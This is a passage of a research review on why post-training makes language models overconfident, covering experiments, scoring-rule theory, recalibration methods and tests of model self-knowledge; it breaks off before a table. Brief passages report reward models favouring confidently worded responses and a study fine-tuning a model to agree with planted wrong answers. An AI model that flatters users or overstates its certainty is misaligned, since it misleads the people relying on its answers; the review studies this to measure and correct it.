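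Zhu and colleagues attribute poor calibration to instruction tuning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 on two sets of instructions and responses, cut to the same size: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration quickly worsened with further passes. Accuracy stayed roughly stable throughout.

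Calibration also depended on the training method. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It often raised ECE by only about 0.001 as training went on, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made calibration visibly worse. When Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, calibration didn't get significantly worse, even after three passes.

This is weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and LoRA had already done little harm to calibration during instruction tuning. They also started from the model whose calibration instruction tuning had damaged most, so RLHF had less left to damage.

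A later test by Nakkiran and colleagues supports the Zephyr result with a different measure of confidence, based on grouping sampled answers that have the same meaning. They tested a Mistral base model and Zephyr after each training stage. The base and instruction-tuned models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated.

| Starting model and study | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
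|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, 7B (He and colleagues) | Confidence rose | Rose further with PPO |
| Mistral, 7B (He and colleagues) | Confidence unchanged | Rose sharply with DPO |
| Llama 1, 7B (Zhu and colleagues) | ECE rose in most settings | No significant further change with PPO |
| Mistral, 7B (Nakkiran and colleagues) | Better calibrated than after DPO | Significant miscalibration with DPO |

Either stage can therefore harm calibration. All four rows are for models with 7 billion parameters, and the two Mistral rows are for the same pipeline, so they provide little evidence about which stage matters more in large commercial models.

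He and colleagues also ran a small experiment to find out what a model has to learn for its calibration to suffer. They trained Llama 1 on an artificial task of picking the option that matched a given English word. Versions of the training that taught only the format, starting the reply with a lettered choice, left accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU close to those of the base model with five examples in its prompt. Versions that taught the model which letter to choose made it overconfident on MMLU, although the task involved none of the knowledge that MMLU tests. DPO on pairs of responses that differed only in the chosen letter had the worst effect.

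### Correcting a tuned model's confidence

He et al. tried the temperature of 2.5 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Using it for every dataset was a strong baseline, but the best temperature could differ greatly between tasks. So although a single temperature worked on Anthropic's model, one setting won't necessarily suit every model and task.

The usual way to choose the temperature T is to take questions with known answers and find the value that gives those answers the highest probability overall. With only five questions per task, this was unreliable, and on OpenBookQA the result was worse than no correction. If the model happens to get all five questions right, for example, the best-fitting temperature is close to 0, which makes the model even more confident.

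He and colleagues had more success choosing T so that the tuned model's probabilities came as close as possible to the base model's on the same questions. Each question then provides a full set of target probabilities instead of a single right answer. This was the only method they tried that improved calibration on every task. But it needs access to the base model and works only if that model is well calibrated.

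Temperature scaling can't change a confidence of exactly 1, because the other options have a probability of 0 and stay there at any temperature. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. The confidences of 1.0 presumably result from rounding.

Recalibration can still lower such confidence values as a group, but it can't separate the wrong answers at 1.0 from the right ones. The same study used a method that first transforms the raw confidence, which reduced GPT-4o's ECE on test questions to 0.048 or less on every benchmark. Average ECE across models was highest on the medical questions of MedMCQA, at 0.074.

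### When fine-tuning improves calibration

The clearest mixed result comes from models that take images as well as text. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of Qwen-VL and two sizes of LLaVA before and after fine-tuning, on several sets of questions about images. Accuracy and average confidence rose. ECE improved on more datasets than it worsened, and on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, it improved for all three models.

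| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Average confidence, before and after | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 54.2%, 74.1% | 0.448, 0.757 | 0.118, 0.075 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 63.6%, 74.1% | 0.423, 0.836 | 0.235, 0.101 |
| Qwen-VL | 74.2%, 76.2% | 0.604, 0.755 | 0.137, 0.079 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that changes in calibration may not be directly tied to fine-tuning. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning raises confidence in these models as it does in text models, but these models start out underconfident. The larger LLaVA's average confidence was 0.213 below its accuracy before fine-tuning and 0.095 above it afterwards. The calibration error shrank because the model was less overconfident after fine-tuning than it had been underconfident before.

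The "before" LLaVA models were also built on Vicuna, an already tuned language model, rather than on a base model. LLaVA's first training stage leaves Vicuna unchanged and trains only the connection from the image encoder. At that stage, the models were much more confident when Chen and colleagues replaced an image with a written description than when they showed the image. After fine-tuning, the difference was small. The models were therefore probably underconfident at first because they used the images poorly, a problem that fine-tuning reduced.

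On text questions from MMLU, the larger LLaVA was worse calibrated than the Vicuna model it was built on, with an ECE of 0.308 compared with 0.253. Qwen-VL-Chat was better calibrated than Qwen-7B, the language model it was built on, with an ECE of 0.099 compared with 0.134. The Qwen result is a real exception to the usual pattern, since Qwen-7B was already overconfident and the tuned model was also more accurate.

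### Six models before and after tuning

The most direct recent evidence comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who in June 2026 compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They tested each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once with the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. They did this to separate the effect of training from that of the template. An earlier study by He and colleagues had also tried both kinds of prompt and found overconfidence with each, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that all earlier work had tested tuned models only in the chat format.

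Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised ECE by 13.1 points, from 0.062 to 0.193. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The table's last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if all the calibration error is overconfidence. As with the base models, the scores fit the top answer better than all four options.

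| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template | Accuracy, tuned with template | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% | 90% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% | 97% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% | 97% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% | 100% |
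| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% | 99% |

Calibration got worse with tuning in all six models, though the change in the larger Llama with the plain prompt is small enough to be noise. The size of the change varied greatly between families. After tuning, the smaller Gemma assigned almost full confidence to every answer. If it had given each one a confidence of exactly 1, its ECE and Brier score would both have been 0.419, and the actual values were 0.421 and 0.416.

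In each family, the larger tuned model has a lower ECE than the smaller one. On these figures, this is because the larger models are right more often, so their high confidence is more often justified. They are not less confident than the smaller models. Both Qwen models have an average confidence of about 97%, and the larger Llama is more confident than the smaller one.

The template had a much smaller effect than training, and almost none on Qwen3 4B. The effect was in the same direction in all six models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues link it to models' higher confidence in answers presented as their own.

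They also asked about each option separately, and measured confidence by the probability that the model called it correct, by a stated percentage or by a phrase such as "somewhat high". In all 18 comparisons (six models, three measures), the tuned model had a higher ECE than the base model, with or without the template. The template had a less consistent effect, lowering ECE in three of the six models when the measure was the probability of calling an option correct.

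The stated percentages were especially poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.41 to 0.71 when the template was used. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4's stated confidence had been better calibrated than its probabilities. Some of the error is due to the test, because three of every four options it asks about are wrong. A model that rated every option 100% certain would have an ECE of 0.75, and the worst of these models came close to doing this.

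### Overconfidence and discrimination

These measurements show that post-training usually makes language models overconfident in the probabilities they assign to answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat this as settled, and the evidence is strong for text models on multiple-choice questions. ECE doesn't measure whether tuned models also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so *Just Ask for Calibration* reports Brier scores as well.

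Suppose a perfectly calibrated base model answers true-or-false questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on half of its answers and 0.6 on the other half. If tuning sharpens its probabilities as a temperature of 0.4 would, these become about 0.996 and 0.73. ECE rises from 0 to 0.11, but the more accurate group still has higher confidence, and applying a temperature of 2.5 restores the original values. If tuning instead raises both groups to 0.99, ECE is 0.24, and recalibration can only give every answer the average accuracy of 0.75 because the confidences no longer distinguish the two groups.

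The results for Llama 3.1 8B look more like the first case. One part of the Brier score is the squared RMS calibration error, which is at least the square of the ECE. The tuned model's ECE with the template is 0.167, so perfect recalibration would lower its Brier score by at least 0.167², or 0.028, from 0.201 to about 0.173 or less. This is close to the base model's 0.171. If the tuned model's confidence didn't discriminate at all between right and wrong answers, the recalibrated score would be 0.213. For the smaller Gemma, the same calculation gives a recalibrated score of at most 0.239, compared with 0.243 for no discrimination, so its confidence may have become nearly useless for picking out mistakes.

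Commercial chat models' confidence also still helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, error rates fell to roughly 10% or below when models answered only the questions on which their recalibrated confidence was at least 90%, and other thresholds worked similarly. Plaut and colleagues found in 2024 that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are correct.

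Further reinforcement learning may not change how well a model's confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, went through another round on seven benchmarks. Accuracy improved, while AUROC stayed at about 0.81. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed only because the model was right more often.

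There is also evidence of a real loss. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on open questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. From the base model to the chat model, AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.792 on TriviaQA and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions, which are drawn from web searches. Cox and colleagues call this a difference in calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination.

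Part of the loss came from the chat model's sensitivity to wording. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731 on the two datasets, while the base model's hardly changed. This closed about half of the gap between the two models on each dataset.

Sampling may also make overconfidence look like a loss of discrimination. Suppose a chat model gives its answers to two questions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99. All 12 samples will agree 99% of the time on the first question and 89% of the time on the second, so the two answers will usually look equally certain. The token probabilities would still show which answer was less certain, but Cox and colleagues did not use them.

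## Why pretraining calibrates a model and later training undoes it

Pretraining rewards a language model for accurate probabilities, while most post-training rewards it only for good responses. This difference is the best available explanation of why base models are usually well calibrated and tuned models are usually overconfident. The explanation rests partly on a theorem and partly on an assumption about what training achieves. Several teams have also traced the loss of calibration to particular features of post-training and designed remedies.

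### The penalty for wrong probabilities

For each token of its training text, a model receives a log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 1.20 for a probability of 0.3. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so a model minimizes its expected loss by giving each token its true probability.

Suppose a model puts 70% on its top answer to each of many questions and is right 60% of the time. If we treat all the other answers as one, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 1.20, or 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. The model would only have to be a little less confident whenever it is about 70% confident, without learning any new facts or which of its answers are wrong. A long training run should produce such an easy improvement.

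### From single tokens to whole answers

This reasoning applies directly to lettered options, where the answer is a single token. It is harder to apply to answers in the model's own words, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore sample many answers to each question and group them by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group's answer is correct. They argue in three steps that base models should be calibrated in this sense.

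They begin by proving that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no easy improvement of this kind is left. Suppose the model's confidence is c and its accuracy at that level of confidence is a. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by a factor eᵗ and then renormalizes. The average log loss changes by

change in loss = ln(1 − c + c × eᵗ) − a × t

At t = 0 the confidence is unchanged, and the slope of the curve is c − a. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards, no factor can lower the loss. If confidence is too high, some factor below 1 will lower the loss. In the example above the best factor is 0.64, which reduces the confidence from 70% to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if adjusting its confidence can barely lower the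 loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They cite a proof of a related result, about minimizing loss over a slightly larger class of models, but nobody has proved the claim for language models as developers train them. The assumption is fairly weak, since it doesn't require training to find the best possible model. But it must hold on each set of test questions, not just on average over the training text, so the questions must resemble that text. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest TruthfulQA, which draws on common misconceptions, as a likely exception. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labeled with letters.

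The last step is to show that the adjustment is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. Suppose 70% of a model's answers about the capital of France are some version of "Paris", and the adjustment should lower this to 60%. A reply that starts with "Paris" is certain to name Paris, so the probability of that first token must fall by a seventh, while the probability of "Rome" must rise by a third. A reply that starts with "The" is still 70% likely to name Paris, so the probability of "The" can stay the same and the model can make the adjustment later in the sentence.

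To do this, at every point a model needs the probability that it will end up with a Paris answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from this probability. Their proof shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that a model will learn it in training.

If all three steps hold, a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it can't identify the correct one.

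### Tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They sampled 50 answers to each question in two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a full sentence.

Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. The theory doesn't explicitly include model size, so it fits these results better than it fits the improvement with size on BIG-bench. The lettered format may explain some of the difference, because small models can have trouble connecting letters to answers, and sampled answers don't involve letters.

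The theory also implies that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, can make the model poorly calibrated. On a hard maths problem, a model usually can't predict its answer before reasoning through it. Base models were indeed poorly calibrated on maths when they reasoned first, but well calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they answered immediately.

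With reasoning, the base models were underconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 samples give the correct answer and the other 20 are scattered over many wrong ones. The confidence is 60%, but if this pattern holds on every problem, the most common answer is always right. The model is therefore underconfident about the majority vote, though 60% is still a good estimate of the chance that any single response is right.

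Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory more directly by measuring how well a model can predict its own answers. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a maths question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give in each of three response styles. Calibration error was high where the add-ons predicted poorly, which was mostly when the models reasoned before answering. This supports the theory, but all 15 combinations of model and style come from one model family and one dataset.

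The three versions of Mistral 7B also fit the theory, since the one trained with DPO was clearly the worst calibrated. Pretraining and instruction tuning both use log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but DPO doesn't use one for the model's answers, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after it.

The theory may also explain why some image classifiers were badly calibrated. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Those who build image classifiers care more about the error rate and often keep training as long as it falls, even if the loss on new images is rising. The resulting classifier's probabilities could then still be easily improved.

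### Instruction tuning on familiar facts

Training with a proper scoring rule isn't enough to keep a model calibrated if it already knows the answers in its training data. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions from OpenBookQA by whether an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on six equally sized mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Calibration got worse as the share of familiar questions rose.

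When the model was trained only on familiar questions, its accuracy on test questions levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. Right and wrong answers both ended up with an average confidence above 85%. When it was trained only on unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.77 after training on familiar questions.

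This closely resembles the mechanism Guo and colleagues described for image classifiers, in which confidence keeps rising after the network has learned the training answers. It may also be why training repeatedly on the same instruction data damaged calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Removing a quarter of the familiar questions from the training data improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so it isn't a reliable solution. The team instead kept all the questions and added a loss term that discourages high confidence only on examples the model already predicts well. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 57% on average and left accuracy about the same.

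### Rewards for correct answers only

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is given many questions that it can't tell apart, where A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model assigns A a probability of 0.6. With the 0-or-1 reward, a model that answers A with probability x, and B otherwise, gets an average reward of 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x). This is 0.52 at x = 0.6 and reaches its maximum of 0.60 at x = 1. The reward therefore pushes the model to put all its probability on its best guess.

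A confidence that the model states in its response has no effect on this reward at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make it count by subtracting a Brier score:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

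If an answer has probability p of being right, stating a confidence of p earns the highest average reward, which is p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so maximizing the reward doesn't require trading accuracy for calibration.

The choice of the Brier score matters because with a log score in its place, a model could gain by giving wrong answers on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0. The Brier term alone would create the same incentive, which Damani and colleagues see as a weakness of earlier methods that rewarded only calibration.

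They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. RLCR is their name for training with the Brier term. The table shows the results for stated confidence, on HotpotQA and averaged over six datasets that weren't used in training.

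| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its ECE was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets. Each figure is exactly the share of answers it got wrong, which is the ECE of a model that always claims to be certain. The drop in ECE on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, is therefore not clear evidence of better calibration. AUROC was 0.50 on both HotpotQA and the other datasets, so the model's stated confidence was useless for finding mistakes. With the Brier term, AUROC rose to 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets.

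The base model's ECE of 0.53 doesn't contradict the theory of pretraining. That theory is about the probabilities a model assigns to answers, and nothing in pretraining requires the confidence it states in writing to be well calibrated.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its HotpotQA error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. RLCR works less well on unfamiliar questions, where its ECE of 0.21 is still high and the model sometimes gives high confidence to several contradictory answers.

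### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers makes overconfidence worse. They took Qwen3 8B, which was already post-trained, and trained it further with a reward for correct answers. The model's average confidence on problems from the AIME, a hard school maths contest, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

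Across five maths benchmarks, ECE measured from token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues isolated overconfidence by calculating a positive calibration error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their printed formula, this score cannot exceed ECE, so they presumably averaged over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in those bins, but they may have contained fewer answers.

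For stated confidence, the positive calibration error fell from 0.426 to 0.363. Discrimination gives clearer evidence of harm, because AUROC dropped both for token probabilities, from 0.796 to 0.749, and for stated confidence, from 0.609 to 0.532.

Ma and colleagues argue that adding a calibration term to the reward, as RLCR does, creates a conflict. In an overconfident model whose confidence is higher on right answers, a training step that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence. A step that lowers confidence tends to make right answers less likely. Their alternative, DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward affects only the tokens of the stated confidence:

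confidence reward = −|confidence − target|

The target is a weighted average of whether this answer was correct and the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same problem. The share matters because the absolute gap isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that is right 60% of the time would do best by claiming to be certain if the gap were measured only against single outcomes.

The table gives average results for stated confidence on the five maths benchmarks.

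| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mainly in accuracy. RLCR lowers accuracy by about 1 or about 4 percentage points, depending on how the team measured the confidence of the model trained only for correctness. That model reached 60.4% when the team read its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for it. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the drop was less than 1 point on the kinds of questions used in training. Separating the rewards seems to help, since DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258 when the team removed the separation.

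### Reward models that favour confident wording

Most chatbot requests, unlike maths problems, have no single correct response, so RLHF scores responses with a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give confident responses higher scores. They added a stated confidence of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. A model trained with such a reward model can therefore raise its score by always claiming to be sure.

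One of their remedies retrains the reward model on responses with random confidence levels attached. For a response that people preferred, the reward model learns to score the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one. For a rejected response, it learns the reverse. If R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, the loss for each pair is

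loss = −log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The other remedy keeps the original reward model but hides the stated confidence from it. It then adjusts the score r according to the confidence s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5)

At a confidence of 0.9, a response that scores 1 point above the recent average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below loses 0.8. The table shows ECE for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. Ordinary RLHF here means PPO with an unmodified reward model.

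| Dataset | Instruction-tuned | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| MMLU, professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Both remedies helped on all four datasets, but the errors remained large on all except CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, where the model was right only about 10% of the time, it was still almost completely overconfident.

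Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF left models less well calibrated than instruction tuning alone. In this setting, that happened with Llama 3 on only two of six datasets. It happened with Mistral 7B on five of six, by less than 0.02 each time. The experiment with identical responses is good evidence that reward models have the bias, but these results don't show that the bias causes most of the overconfidence in tuned models.

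The adjusted reward isn't a proper scoring rule either. It is proportional to s − 0.5, so a model always does best by stating full confidence or none. One would expect this to do more to teach a model which answers deserve high confidence than what number to state. On CommonsenseQA the opposite happened, with ECE falling sharply while AUROC stayed at 0.58.

Rewarding confident language also doesn't necessarily change the probabilities behind a model's answers. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3 8B to agree with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for sounding certain. Its ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 0.097 before training to 0.103 after, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.38). The training was short, so a stronger version might have had more effect, but the result doesn't support the "collapse" in the title.

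### Preference collapse

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how alignment training damages the calibration of token probabilities. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would give the preferred response 70% of the two responses' combined probability. RLHF and DPO tend to push that share well above 70%, a problem known as preference collapse. The paper argues that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

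This explanation fits He and colleagues' finding that DPO on responses differing only in the chosen letter did the most damage to calibration. It also suggests that a model could recover by training on questions with known answers, using log loss again. Xiao and colleagues do this after preference training has finished, because the earlier versions of a model are often unavailable. When they train further for accuracy, they add a second term:

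loss = log loss on the correct answer + λ × calibration penalty

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. In each round, the method sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin. Training then moves the model's confidence on each question towards the accuracy of that question's bin. Across several models and kinds of preference training, ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065.

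The theory behind the penalty is less convincing. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model can't be perfectly calibrated above some level of accuracy. But a model can always reduce ECE on its top answers to zero without changing any of them, by giving each one a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Any conflict between accuracy and calibration must therefore come from the training method or from a stricter measure, such as one that covers every option.

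If the training questions teach the model something new, their results are compatible with the finding that fine-tuning on familiar facts causes overconfidence. Further training on questions the model has already mastered would probably raise its confidence again, which is a practical reason for the penalty.

### The base model as a guide

All these remedies require more training, and most need correct answers or human preferences. A less demanding approach is to leave the tuned model unchanged and choose a temperature that brings its probabilities close to those of the base model, as He and colleagues did. Luo and colleagues found that this can make the tuned model underconfident, and traced the problem to questions on which the two models choose different answers.

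Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, while the tuned model correctly chooses C and gives the other three equal probabilities. The base model gives C only 0.1 because it got the question wrong, so matching that probability would lower the tuned model's confidence in a right answer. No temperature can make C less likely than the other options, so the closest match to the base model is 0.25 for each option, which requires an infinite temperature. A few such questions can make the temperature fitted across all questions far too high.

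Luo and colleagues therefore use only questions on which the models agree. Their method, DACA, chooses the temperature that minimizes

loss = average over agreed questions of KL(base model's probabilities, tuned model's probabilities)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method needs no correct answers. On MMLU, it lowered the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly better than the 0.098 from a temperature fitted to labelled questions. The guide doesn't even have to be the tuned model's own base model. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, the ECE of GPT-4o on the medical questions of MedMCQA fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

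DACA fits its temperature without the questions on which the models disagree, but still applies it to them. In January 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues proposed Dual-Align, which also uses those questions, in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer after each one. When the base and tuned models agreed on the final answer, their provisional answers were similar throughout, and the tuned model was only more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their provisional answers diverged sharply at some middle layer.

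For questions with a sharp split, Dual-Align gives less weight to matching the final probabilities and more to matching how evenly the support for each model's chosen answer is spread over the layers after the split. It still produces a single temperature.

| Tuned model, ECE on MMLU | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted to labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
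| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

The team believes that post-training makes a model commit to an answer too early and too rigidly. The improvement in ECE doesn't establish this, because the layers affect the result only through the choice of temperature. Dual-Align also needs the layer-by-layer calculations of both models, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-4o. DACA needs only the probabilities that such a model gives the options.

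## What calibration says about models knowing what they know

Temperature scaling can make an overconfident model well calibrated without giving it any new information about its answers. Good calibration therefore isn't enough to show that a model knows what it knows. That phrase can mean at least three things:

- **Calibrated probabilities.** Confidence matches how often the answers are right.
- **Usable discrimination.** Confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so a user can tell which answers to check.
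- **Accurate self-report.** When asked, the model states how likely it is to be right, and its statement depends on its own knowledge instead of only on how hard the question looks.

ECE measures calibration and AUROC measures discrimination, but a model could score well on both by recognizing which questions are hard. Testing self-report therefore also requires a comparison with an outsider, such as another model.

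### The argument, premise by premise

Kadavath and colleagues describe calibration as a way to "bootstrap towards self-knowledge". They argue that a model must know something about what it knows if it can give calibrated answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" To get there from multiple-choice results, the argument needs five premises:

1. The probabilities a model gives to listed options match how often those options are right.
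2. The model can judge whether an option is right on its own, as well as compare it with the others.
3. It can do the same for answers it wrote itself.
4. Its judgement depends on what it knows, beyond how hard the question is for models in general.
5. The confidence it states agrees with this judgement.

Large base models come close to satisfying the first premise when the options have letters. The other four don't follow from it.

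The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose half of a test is easy trivia, which a model gets right 90% of the time, and half is hard trivia, which it gets right 50% of the time. The model can distinguish only the two kinds of question, and gives a confidence of 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.5 on the hard ones. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.74. But anyone who had seen its average score on each kind of question could give the same confidences without knowing anything about its individual answers.

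### Judging one answer at a time

Suppose the right answer is missing from a multiple-choice list, and the three remaining options have chances of 4%, 2% and 2%. A model that only compares the options would put 50% on the most likely one, whereas a model that judges each option separately would put 92% on "none of the above" if the list included it.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this by replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". On MMLU, accuracy dropped sharply, and the probability of that last option became much less well calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model seemed biased against "none of the above", and 20 worked examples didn't help. This counts against the second premise, but not decisively, because a learned habit of avoiding the phrase would have the same effect. When the same model judged whether a single proposed answer was true, it was well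 calibrated except near certainty.

To test the third premise, the team had models write their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and LAMBADA, a set of passages missing their last word. In a new prompt, the team then showed the model one of its answers and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True".

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the model could already rank its answers, and the examples mostly helped it assign accurate probabilities. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

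Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written the answers. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to detect because they are answers it rates as plausible.

Showing the model five of its own answers to a question before asking about one of them improved the results, mainly on tasks with short answers. If four of the five name Thomas Jefferson, any reader of the prompt could see that the answers mostly agree and use that as evidence, so the improvement doesn't require the model to have special access to its own knowledge.

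### Predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then added a small output to the model and trained it to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

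The table shows how well this carried over to other tasks. "Broader training" covered trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming, but not GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

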